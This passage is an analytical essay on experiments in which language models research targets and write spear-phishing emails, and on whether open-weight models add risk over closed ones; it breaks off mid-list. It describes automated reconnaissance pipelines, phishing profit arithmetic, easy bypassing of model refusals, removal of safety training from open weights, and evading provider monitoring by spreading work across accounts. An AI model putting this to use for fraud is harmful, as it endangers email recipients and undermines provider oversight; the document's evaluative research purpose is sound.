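# Spear phishing written by language models: what the experiments show, and whether open models add to the risk

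## How spear phishing works, and what a test of open models would need

Phishing is fraud that uses a seemingly trustworthy message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file, reveal data or pay. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient with facts about that person, such as a colleague's name or a recent conference talk. The FBI received just over one million complaints of internet crime in 2025, and according to SecurityWeek nearly one-fifth of them concerned phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity). Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that spear phishing accounts for only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The estimate comes from Barracuda Networks, which sells email security.

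Since 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a spear phisher's work. Julian Hazell had models write emails to British MPs but sent none of them. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 recruited participants. Czybik and colleagues ran a field experiment on about 7,700 people at a university. These studies also bear on a policy dispute over whether models that anyone can download help attackers more than models that stay on a company's servers.

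### The attacker's steps

A spear phisher chooses targets, gathers facts about them, writes the message, sends it, and uses the response to get money or access. Email addresses are usually public, since universities and firms list their staff online, and the same pages often supply the facts. Security specialists call this gathering of public information "reconnaissance". It is slow by hand because someone has to read several pages, work out which of two people with the same name is the right one, and pick a detail that would make a request believable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the finished email then has to pass spam filters, which inspect it whether a person or a model wrote it.

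A click earns the attacker nothing by itself. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that stolen bank passwords are worth little because banks reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The thief therefore needs "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule lasts for one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does. Other frauds don't need a stolen password. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as, say, a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to make a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from this crime at $3 billion.

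### Reach against personalisation

Before language models, an attacker had to choose between writing to many people and writing well to a few. Herley describes this choice with the condition that a profit-seeking attacker carries on only while the average gain exceeds the average cost, or E(G) − C > 0. The average gain includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding victims and cashing out.

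Mass phishing scales well because doubling the number of recipients adds very little cost. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N). Spear phishing needs work on each target, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley grants that a well-researched message may succeed much more often, but it is worthwhile only for targets who promise an unusually high return. Herley concludes that most people never face such an attack, however careless they are, because they are not worth the effort.

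Worthwhile targets are hard to find. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would fall for the attack and yield a profit, and that the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. By Herley's arithmetic, the attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among everyone else.

Cheap text could remove that constraint. If a success brings in $400 and one email costs $20 to research and write, the attacker breaks even at one success in 20 attempts. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a machine-personalised email at about $0.03, which lowers the break-even rate to one success in roughly 13,000 attempts. If one person in every 10,000 is a profitable target, the attacker no longer needs to choose targets and can profit by writing to everybody.

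The $400 and the $20 are invented figures. With them, each email brings in four cents on average and costs three, so one more cent of expense per email would eliminate the profit. The three cents cover only the personalisation, while Herley's cost includes every step up to getting the money. Language models make the middle of the attack cheap, but they do much less to help attackers get the stolen money out through mules.

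### Open-weight and closed models

Training a language model sets the values of billions of numbers, called its parameters or weights. People can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model privately and alter it. They can use a closed model only through its maker's service, where the maker can refuse, log and block requests. An open-weight release need not include the training data or the code. It may come with a licence that forbids misuse, but Kapoor and colleagues note that malicious users can easily ignore the licence and that a developer cannot recall copies already in circulation.

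The best open-weight models now trail the best public closed ones by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on 3 December 2026 using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

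Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six under a stricter rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. It suspects the true gap is larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their strongest systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a lag of four to seven months on hacking skills in mid-2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months.

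None of these figures measures how well a model writes persuasive email, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. For phishing, the lag probably matters less than how capable open-weight models already are. Heiding and colleagues worked mainly with two closed models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the late-2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI has found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

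### How openness could help an attacker

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than with the best available alternative. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore their uplift over closed models and older methods. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, including Hazell's, against this standard and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Openness could add to the risk of spear phishing in four ways.

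Open models can be much cheaper to run. When AISI ran the same long hacking test on several models, a run cost about $85 at advertised rates with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. But writing an email is a much smaller task. Hazell's emails cost only a few cents each, so even a free model would have saved only tens of dollars per thousand. That could matter to someone who sends mass emails and makes a cent on each, but it would hardly matter to someone targeting a company's finance director.

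Attackers can also use open-weight models to get round refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but AISI reports that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. Some models also have weak safeguards to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper studied software exploits rather than phishing, and was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer. Phishing emails are harder for any safeguard to catch, because a fraudulent request to confirm an appointment can read exactly like a genuine one. Heiding and colleagues obtained phishing emails from closed models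 despite their safeguards, and the models never refused to do the reconnaissance. If closed models comply anyway, an attacker gains little from an open model that doesn't refuse.

Monitoring can work even when a refusal fails. The maker of a closed model can notice that one account is producing thousands of personalised messages, close the account and keep the logs. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine this way. Czybik and colleagues assume an attacker who runs models locally to keep the operation secret. An attacker who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company has less secrecy, because the host knows which model its customer is using and could cooperate with the developer.

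Finally, an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change how it performs a task. Messages that drew clicks in one campaign could serve as examples for the next. Some makers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they set the terms and technical limits. It would take an experiment to find out how much fine-tuning raises the click rate of messages from a model that already writes fluently.

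### Three comparisons

Experiments on AI phishing compare different things, and it is easy to take the result of one comparison for the answer to another.

Many experiments compare AI-written spear phishing with generic phishing. This shows whether the automated method works better than the old mass mailing, but the emails often differ in both who wrote them and how much they are tailored. A higher click rate may therefore be due entirely to the tailoring. Czybik and colleagues addressed this by including generic emails written by a model.

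Comparing AI with a skilled human tests whether AI can replace the human's labour. Even if the two perform equally well, the attacker benefits, because AI gets the same result for cents instead of an hour's work.

To measure what openness adds, a test must compare an open model with a closed one. Suppose emails written by an open-weight model get triple the click rate of generic phishing. If a closed model would also write such emails when asked, and they would get the same click rate, openness hasn't made the emails more persuasive.

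To compare an open model with a closed one, researchers would assign recipients at random to the two models, give both models the same facts about each person, and send all the emails in the same way. Both models would have to be available to attackers on the same date, since each new release changes the gap between open and closed models. Researchers would also have to count refusals as failures for the attacker, because leaving out the emails that the closed model declines to write would hide one of the effects being tested.

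### Click rates and sample sizes

The click rate is the share of recipients who click the link in a test email. It does not measure money or passwords lost. It also varies with the pretext, the audience and the email filters, so rates of 10% in one study and 30% in another do not show which system is more effective.

Any measured rate is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with it. For a rate p among n people, the interval is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 10 of 100 people click, the rate is 10% and the interval is about 4% to 16%. With 3,800 people, the same rate has an interval of about 9% to 11%.

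Differences between good models are likely to be small, and small differences take many people to detect. Suppose that one model's emails have a true click rate of 10% and the other's 12%. By convention researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The number of people per group is then approximately

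n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.10 and 0.12 this becomes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group and 7,700 in all. That is the size of the whole university experiment, which divided its participants among several kinds of email. Telling 10% from 11% would take about 14,700 people per group, while telling 10% from 20% would take fewer than 200.

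Heiding and colleagues calculated that 100 to 125 people would be enough to detect a large effect at the same thresholds. They acknowledged that their 101 participants were too few for a systematic comparison of language models. In a trial with 25 people per group and click rates near one half, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models is about 28 percentage points either way. Such a trial could find no significant difference even if one model were far better than the other.

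### Why clicks cannot show the effect of monitoring

A large enough trial could detect the benefit of fine-tuning if one of the models had been fine-tuned. Counting refusals would show what the closed model's training prevents, and comparing the bills would show the difference in price, but none of these measurements would show the effect of monitoring.

A click rate measures clicks per email sent, so it doesn't show how monitoring changes the number of emails an attacker can send. Suppose an open and a closed model both achieve a click rate of exactly 10%. The closed model's maker bans the attacker after 500 emails and 50 clicks, while an attacker using the open model goes on to send 50,000 emails and get 5,000 clicks. Even a perfect trial would show no difference between the models, although the second campaign did a hundred times the harm. The trial also wouldn't count people who never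 start because they fear the logs will identify them.

The real effect could also be close to zero. A banned attacker may open another account the same day, or spread the work over so many accounts that none stands out. To measure the effect, researchers would need records of which accounts providers closed for phishing, how many messages each had produced by then, and what their owners did next.

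## Hazell's 2023 study of emails to British MPs

*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Hazell, 2023) is the earliest of the three main studies. Hazell, a master's student at Oxford with no formal background in cybersecurity, had models write tailored emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament. He sent none of them, so the study has no click rate, and he based his claim that the emails are realistic on his own reading of samples. Heiding and colleagues later sent fully automated emails, and 54% of recipients clicked.

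### From Wikipedia page to email

Hazell had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a short program that copied the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019. He then had GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, condense each page into a biography. A model then wrote each MP an email using details from the biography, such as constituency, party and interests. Hazell credits both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the emails in the abstract, but mentions only GPT-3.5 in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

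In the printed samples, the sender poses as a constituent and asks the MP to open an attached report. Hazell also got GPT-4 to write basic malware of the kind criminals hide in attachments. He notes that most such code is rudimentary and probably no better than malware already in circulation.

MPs are unusually easy to research. Each has a Wikipedia page in much the same format, so one program could collect all the facts, and Hazell hardly had to deal with people who share a name. An accountant at a medium-sized firm has no such page. Hazell also doesn't say how many biographies contained errors.

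The sample emails improve with each newer model. The email from GPT-3, the oldest, could have gone to any MP, and the one from GPT-3.5 is rather vague. GPT-4's email mentions one MP's earlier career and trade-union family. Hazell concedes that parts of the emails seem exaggerated or contrived. He was the only judge, and he knew which model had written each email. Staff in an MP's office, who regularly read letters from constituents, might have been harder to convince.

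### Costs and savings

GPT-3.5 wrote each email in an average of 14 seconds for less than a cent. At that rate, writing 600 emails one after another would take two hours and twenty minutes and cost under $6. GPT-4 emails cost a few cents each.

Hazell also states that Claude could write 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours. He seems to have extrapolated this from the one Claude email in his appendix, which cost one cent and took seven seconds. At that rate, 1,000 emails would cost $10 and take about 1 hour 57 minutes.

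The model's fee is only part of an attacker's cost. If preparation costs a fixed amount F and the model costs c per email, the average cost of N emails is F/N + c. Hazell needed a few hours to design the prompt, collect the facts and generate the emails. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, three hours would make F $60. That is 10 cents for each of 600 MPs, more than ten times the GPT-3.5 fee per email. Spread over 60,000 recipients, $60 is a tenth of a cent each, and the model's fee starts to matter. But 60,000 ordinary people don't all have Wikipedia pages, so preparation would cost more.

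Hazell argues that models reduce the mental effort, money and skill criminals need. A model can search through long, disorganised pages and write at any hour without tiring, and it rarely makes spelling mistakes. Using it costs cents and saves a person's time. It also lets people with little expertise produce convincing emails and simple malware, so they can concentrate on planning.

All three savings are plausible, but Hazell didn't measure any of them against a person writing the same emails by hand. A small experiment did compare SNAP_R, an older system that he cites, with a person. SNAP_R produced phishing tweets six times as fast, with a similar click rate. The evidence on skill is mostly Hazell's own experience. He was a graduate student who could direct a model to write a data-collection program, so he may not be typical of low-skilled criminals.

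### One open-weight model

Hazell tested only one open model, and only briefly. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, which he considered one of the most capable open models then available. On what he calls a superficial examination, its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's and less sophisticated than GPT-4's. The model was also more erratic, giving some fairly convincing answers, some poor ones and some irrelevant ones. Hazell concluded that criminals could still exploit it.

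Even this may be generous, because the LLaMA email that Hazell prints is barely spear phishing. Its greeting is impersonal, and it mentions nothing about the recipient except the constituency. The GPT-3.5 sample at least refers to the MP's experience in health policy.

Hazell doesn't report how many of the model's emails he read, which matters because the output varies so much. If half of a model's emails are usable, someone who reads three has a one-in-four chance of seeing only good ones or only bad ones. The variability would also be a bigger problem for attackers with many targets. Someone writing to one finance director can generate ten drafts and keep the best, while someone writing to thousands of people must either send whatever the model produces or have the emails screened.

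The check also didn't test most of what makes an open model different. Hazell used LLaMA through HuggingChat, a website run by Hugging Face, rather than on a private machine. He didn't fine-tune it on phishing emails, and he doesn't report what it cost or how often it refused. So the check suggests that one open model could write a passable email in early 2023, but it doesn't show that an attacker would have had any reason to prefer it to GPT-3.5.

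### Intent and controlled access

Hazell's policy argument begins with the difficulty of recognising a phishing email while a model is writing it. A request for one can look just like a request for a marketing email, since they differ mainly in the sender's intent. Anderljung and Hazell made the same point two months earlier in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). A model trained to refuse suspicious requests will refuse some honest users and still help criminals who hide their purpose. Hazell got past the refusals easily. He doubts that filtering the training data would work any better, since nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to write phishing emails without harming its ability to write ordinary ones.

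Anderljung and Hazell put this trade-off into a formula. In simplified form, a restriction is worthwhile if

(harm from all misuse / value of all legitimate use) × (share of misuse blocked / share of legitimate use blocked) > 1

Suppose a model does 50 times as much good through honest emails as it does harm through phishing. A filter is then worthwhile only if it blocks phishing at more than 50 times the rate it blocks honest emails. If the text gives no clue to the sender's intent, the filter blocks both at the same rate and does 50 times as much harm as it prevents.

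Hazell therefore prefers structured access, which in practice means keeping the model closed. The provider could then ban abusive customers and help the police trace an email by matching it to stored outputs. He also suggests having a small model sort requests by risk and pass the suspicious ones to a stronger model. If these models checked only one request at a time, they would face the same problem as refusals. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a provider can instead judge a user's behaviour over many outputs. An account that writes to 600 MPs in the names of different constituents is easier to recognise than one that writes a single, unremarkable letter.

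Hazell recommends structured access, but his own experiment gives no evidence that it would stop a phishing campaign. He wrote his emails through OpenAI's service, which provides this kind of access, and he doesn't report that the company intervened. OpenAI may not have been looking for this pattern in 2023, or a few hundred emails may have been too few to stand out.

Hazell argues that open models further weaken structured access, because providers can't see what users do with them and users can fine-tune them on harmful examples. He does not call for a ban, saying it was not yet clear whether open models could do enough harm to justify one. He thinks structured access is still worth having as long as the best closed models keep a non-trivial lead over open ones.

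Closed models' lead over open models has now shrunk to months, and it offered little protection against phishing even in 2023. GPT-3.5 was good enough for Hazell's purposes, and he roughly estimated that an open model had already matched it.

Hazell revised the paper in December 2023, a few months after he joined Coefficient Giving, a funder, to work on grants for AI governance. He changed the title to *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, dropping the claim that models can effectively scale up campaigns. In the May abstract he had stated as a finding that the emails were realistic and cheap, but in the new one he claims only some evidence for this. He also concedes that there was little evidence of open models causing serious harm. He doesn't seem to have returned to the study publicly since.

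### The marginal-risk test

Two months after Hazell revised the paper, Kapoor and colleagues published their six-step marginal-risk test. They applied it to the May version.

| Step | What an analyst should establish | Verdict on Hazell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Clear: low-skilled attackers leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm the crime does without open models | Partial: examples of successful attacks, but no broader estimate of harm |
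| Existing defences | How well current protections work | Absent: a brief discussion, with little on how effective they are |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the existing risk | Absent: no analysis of whether open models help attackers get past email and operating-system defences |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could handle the added risk | Partial: proposals for AI filters and governance, but no analysis of whether they are needed |
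| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent: no analysis of whether, for example, existing defences would fail |

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, and conclude only that Hazell's study, on its own, doesn't show that open models increase the risk to society. They are right, and the study's gap on existing defences is serious. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses phishing to illustrate such defences. Email providers scan messages and senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malware. Hazell's emails asked MPs to open an attachment, so the emails would have faced both defences, and nobody knows how many would have got through. A fraudulent request for a bank transfer contains no malware and would only have to pass the email scan.

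Kapoor and colleagues fault Hazell for not showing that open models help attackers get past email filters. The best reply on his behalf is that a filter treats an email the same way whether GPT-4 or LLaMA wrote it, so sending the emails would have revealed little about the effect of openness.

Monitoring is the more important difference. Hazell discusses it, and Kapoor and colleagues also count it among the ways open models differ from closed ones. Hazell can therefore argue that openness adds to the risk, but he does not measure how much.

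Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the argument assumes closed models are well guarded. Their test requires analysts to check the safeguards of closed models, and Hazell's experience with OpenAI suggests that those safeguards did little.

Hazell's side can also point out that evidence of harm usually arrives after a model's release, when nobody can recall the copies. And if analysts compare each new open model only with those already available, every release may look harmless even though together they add up to a large change. Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes judging models by their level of capability, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. This would avoid the problem with comparing each release only to earlier ones, but it would do little about the emails in Hazell's study. Anyone could already download a model that wrote passable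 ones, and restricting later models would not make it unavailable.

Later models could still make other kinds of fraud easier. Narayanan, a co-author of the marginal-risk paper, considers personalised conversation a bigger threat than cheaper messages. Hazell likewise expected AI agents to win a victim's trust by chatting before attacking, but his experiment covered only single emails.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's two lead authors, has not ruled out that open models make scams worse. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), he said he saw clear evidence of marginal risk from AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He placed voice cloning and other scams "somewhere in between", because models had become more capable but it was still uncertain how far existing defences would hold.

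## Heiding and colleagues' click-rate experiments of 2023 and 2024

Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues sent their emails to participants and counted the clicks, which Hazell had not done. They ran one experiment in 2023 with 112 participants and another in late 2024 with 101. In the first, participants clicked much less often on an email that GPT-4 wrote alone than on one that people had designed. In the second, they clicked on fully automated emails at the same rate as on emails by human experts. The researchers did not send participants any text from an open-weight model.

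### The 2023 experiment

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues describe the first experiment in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. They recruited people through flyers around university campuses and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card. The volunteers answered questions about their hobbies, favourite shops and newsletters, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be tracked.

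The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 28. Every email offered a Starbucks gift card, because Starbucks was one of the brands volunteers had mentioned. The control group received an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers. A second group received an email that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request. People designed the third group's email using a set of rules called the V-Triad, and GPT-4 wrote the fourth group's email using the same rules.

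Arun Vishwanath, a co-author, set out the V-Triad in a 2022 book. It has three parts:

- Credibility is whether the message looks genuine. A familiar brand, the recipient's name and clean spelling all help.
- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive the message now. A link to next semester's timetable is plausible only to a student at the right university.
- Customizability is whether the message behaves as the recipient expects, for instance by including the usual unsubscribe link.

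The human-designed Starbucks email had a logo, the participant's name and university, an unsubscribe link and a button for claiming the card. GPT-4's own email didn't name the university. The researchers added the university's name and a logo in the combined version.

Heiding and colleagues report two click rates for each group. The lower rate counts everyone in the group, but only 77 of the 112 participants answered the follow-up message and claimed their reward, and some of the others may not have been checking their email. The higher rate leaves out these inactive people.

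| Email | Click rate, everybody | Click rate, active people only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human design with the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

These ranges show only how much the result depends on the treatment of people who stayed silent, so they are not confidence intervals. The higher rates are also biased upwards, because the researchers counted a click as activity and therefore never removed anyone who had clicked.

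The problem is clearest for the combined email. Dividing its lower click rate, 43%, by its higher one, 81%, gives 53%, so the higher rate leaves out nearly half of that group. The same calculation for the human-designed email gives 87%, so its higher rate leaves out only about one person in eight. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the combined email did almost as well as the human-designed one or better, but "better" depends on about a dozen clicks among some 15 people.

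The human design's lead over GPT-4 alone is better supported. Counting all participants, it is 39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 63. GPT-4's lead over the old scam email is only 11 points, with an interval from about 11 points worse to 33 points better. But each group received a single design, so the experiment compared four particular emails rather than four methods. The human design may have done better because of its logo and button as much as its wording.

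Two other features make the rates hard to apply to real attacks. Every email had a footer explaining that it came from a research study, although only one participant mentioned noticing it. People who didn't click received the same email again three days later, which gave them a second chance to click.

In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) replaced the ranges with single figures close to their midpoints: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the human design and 62% for the combination. They also wrote that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing, but that is close to the result for the combination, which they call semi-automated, while the automated emails got 37%.

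### The automated campaign of 2024

The first experiment automated only the writing. Heiding and colleagues estimated that an attacker who did spear phishing by hand would have to earn at least $4.60 from each successful email to make it worthwhile. They projected that this would fall to 12 cents if software gathered the facts as well as writing the emails. They then built such software for the second experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first reported the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and a journal version followed in 2026.

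Heiding and colleagues recruited the 101 participants in much the same way as before, but asked them only for their university affiliation and field. GPT-4o then researched each person by searching Google and reading pages such as personal and workplace websites, usually stopping after two to five sources. It compiled a profile of the person's projects, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email, which the software sent.

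The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The two groups that received AI-written emails had 51 people in total, so these percentages correspond to about 45, four and two profiles.

This is a strong result, but the task was fairly easy. The affiliation and field helped the software tell apart people with the same name, and people at universities often have public pages about their work. An attacker with a university's staff list would have the same help, but one with only a name and a private email address would not.

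The four groups were:

- Control: 3 of 26 people clicked (12%). The email was an adapted piece of spam advertising a research workshop.
- Human expert: 13 of 24 clicked (54%). The email invited people to apply for research positions.
- Fully automated: 14 of 26 clicked (54%).
- Automated with human edits: 14 of 25 clicked (56%).

In the last group, two of the researchers checked each profile and email and improved them where they saw a need. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three-quarters of those changes affected only one or a few words. The edited and unedited emails drew 14 clicks each, so the experiment gives little evidence that editing helped.

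To measure how much work the software saved, two of the researchers did the same job by hand for four people. On average, they took 23 minutes and 27 seconds to gather the facts and 10 minutes and 10 seconds to write the email, or about 34 minutes in all. Checking and editing the software's work took 2 minutes and 41 seconds. Without any checking, the only cost was about four cents per email in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic. The sample is small, but even if the manual time were half as long, the saving would still be large.

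### Did the software match the experts?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that automated emails now perform on par with those of human experts. The two click rates were equal, but the samples were small. With 14 clicks among the 26 people who received automated emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%, and the range for the experts' emails is almost the same. The true click rate for automated emails could therefore be anywhere from nearly 28 percentage points below the experts' rate to 27 points above it. Narrowing that margin to five points either way would take about 770 people in each group.

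The researchers chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and they found one. The automated emails' click rate was 42 percentage points higher than the control email's, with an interval of roughly 20 to 65. Part of this gap may come from what the emails offered. The control email asked for a fee of several hundred dollars and advertised a workshop starting in February 2024, months before the other emails' application deadlines in November. The automated email that the researchers print as an example proposes a research collaboration and asks for no money.

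The human baseline has problems too. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, and they wrote one email for the whole group. It suited students and researchers in general but didn't mention any recipient's own work, whereas the automated emails could refer to a recipient's latest paper. The experiment therefore compared tailored automated emails with a semi-personalised human one. The researchers might have done better with half an hour for each recipient.

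A mistake also affected 11 of the experts' 24 emails. The link should have covered a few words, but it ran through the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, or about 72%, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended, or 38%. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link caught the eye or that the slip made the sender seem human, but add that the difference could be chance. If the mistake did raise the click rate, the experts' intended email would have a true rate below 54%, and the software outperformed the experts instead of matching them, but 13 people are too few to tell.

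Counting all participants, the click rate for emails written by AI alone rose from 30% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, while the rate for human-written emails fell from 69% to 54%. If the human-written emails had matched their 2023 rate, the AI emails would still have been 15 points behind. People probably did not become worse at phishing within a year, but the offer changed from a gift card to a research position, the second set of emails had no graphics, and the participants were different. These changes also make it hard to say how much of the AI's rise came from better models.

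Inactive participants may have lowered all the 2024 click rates, since only 60 of the 101 people either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. But the participants had signed up to receive emails, which could have made them more likely to click than strangers. The researchers also dropped control emails that spam filters blocked in pilot tests, so the click rates cover only messages that got through. No filter blocked an AI-written email. All the participants had some link to a university, unlike those in Heiding's later study of older people.

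Microsoft published the same 54% click rate and 4.5-fold increase in a 2025 report on cyber threats. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the report also gives a 12% click rate for ordinary phishing and a profit increase of up to 50 times. All these figures match the 101-person experiment, so they probably come from it and are not independent confirmation.

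### What a free model would save

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a phisher would earn. In simplified form, their calculation is

profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) × n − w

Here m is the money from one successful fraud, p is the click rate, and q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. C is the cost of an email apart from labour, n is the number of emails per hour, and w is the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere.

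For the automated group they set m at $136, an industry estimate, and p at 0.538. They put q at 0.0235. C is five cents: four for the models and one for new web domains, since spam filters block domains that send too many emails. They allow one minute of the phisher's time per email, which makes 60 emails an hour, and use the average American wage of $34.55. The result is

($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − $0.05) × 60 − $34.55 ≈ $66 an hour

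A free model would remove the four-cent fee and raise the profit to about $68. Each email brings in $1.72 on average, so the fee hardly matters. The phisher's minute of work costs 58 cents, about 14 times the fee. Running an open-weight model also takes hardware and electricity, so the real saving would be smaller.

The least certain number is q. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed one from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35% of visitors go on to buy or sign up. Their low and high values come from real estate and from food and drink. The choice of value changes the profit far more than the model's fee does:

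| Share of clicks that pay | Profit per hour, paid model | Profit per hour, free model | Break-even size, paid model | Break-even size, free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$11 | −$9 | 45,860 people | about 41,000 |
| 2.35% | $66 | $68 | 9,878 people | about 9,600 |
| 7.9% | $310 | $312 | 2,832 people | about 2,800 |

The break-even size is the number of people a phisher must email to recover the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that cost at $16,120, or 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time at $62 an hour. For this calculation they value the phisher's time at $2.25 an hour, a global average. The free-model columns show the results of their method without the four-cent fee.

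At the middle value, a phisher who breaks even has spent about $395 on model fees and $16,120 on development. Free weights remove only the model fees. Heiding and colleagues point out that downloading and prompting an open model does not produce an automated system for mass phishing. They acknowledge that existing open-source tools could make development cheaper. Free software for the whole campaign could therefore save a phisher much more than a free language model.

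A free model would also have to write equally good emails. At the middle value of q, each percentage point of click rate is worth about three cents per email. If the free model's click rate were 52% instead of 53.8%, the phisher would lose more revenue than the four cents saved.

The profit estimates are probably too high. Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this inflates their estimates. Herley's money mules would also take a share. These costs would lower the profit with either model, and the free one would still save only four cents per email. The fee matters only when an email earns almost nothing. With a click rate of 53.8% and no labour costs, that would mean fewer than one click in about 1,500 led to a payment.

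The calculation also makes human phishing look less profitable than it was in the experiment. Heiding and colleagues assume the experts spend 30 minutes on every email, which gives a loss of $31 an hour at the middle value of q. But the experts wrote only one email for 24 people. If the half-hour covers all 24, the same formula gives a profit of about $48 an hour, fairly close to the software's $66. A more varied group would need several versions, so the software's advantage would grow with the size and diversity of the group.

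### Why no participant received an email from Llama

The software could also use open-weight models, and the researchers experimented with Meta's Llama 3.1. They never used it to email participants, because the sample was too small to compare several models and because, in their internal evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails best combined credibility, relevance and natural language.

Both reasons are sensible, but they leave Llama's click rate unknown. The internal evaluation reflects the researchers' taste, and they do not report how far behind Llama was. They had taken a different view after the first experiment, when they printed sample emails from four models, including one based on LLaMA, and judged them similar enough that GPT-4's result would probably apply to the others. They did not test that prediction on recipients either.

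Llama wrote 50 emails to invented people for a test of phishing detection. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms would be rare in a real inbox, since a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still flag none of the 18 about one time in 20.

The researchers did not try fine-tuning. In the 2024 version they say that it requires an open model or access to the weights, but some makers of closed models sell fine-tuning. The automated and edited emails together drew only 28 clicks, which would have been very little data to train on.

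## Experiments in which open-weight models wrote the emails

Czybik and colleagues had an open-weight model write spear-phishing emails and sent them to real people, which Heiding and colleagues had not done. The experiment, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. About 10% of the people who received one of these emails clicked. That is clearly more than for generic emails, but the difference is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. No group received spear-phishing emails written by a closed model.

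### The Braunschweig experiment

The researchers gathered staff email addresses from public web pages, as an attacker would, and searched Google for each address. They found public information about 4,010 people and none about the other 3,731. For people with public information, three small open-weight models did the rest of the work on one graphics card:

- Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, read up to five web pages per person and extracted whatever concerned that person.
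- DeepSeek-R1, in a version with 14 billion parameters, combined the extracts into a profile.
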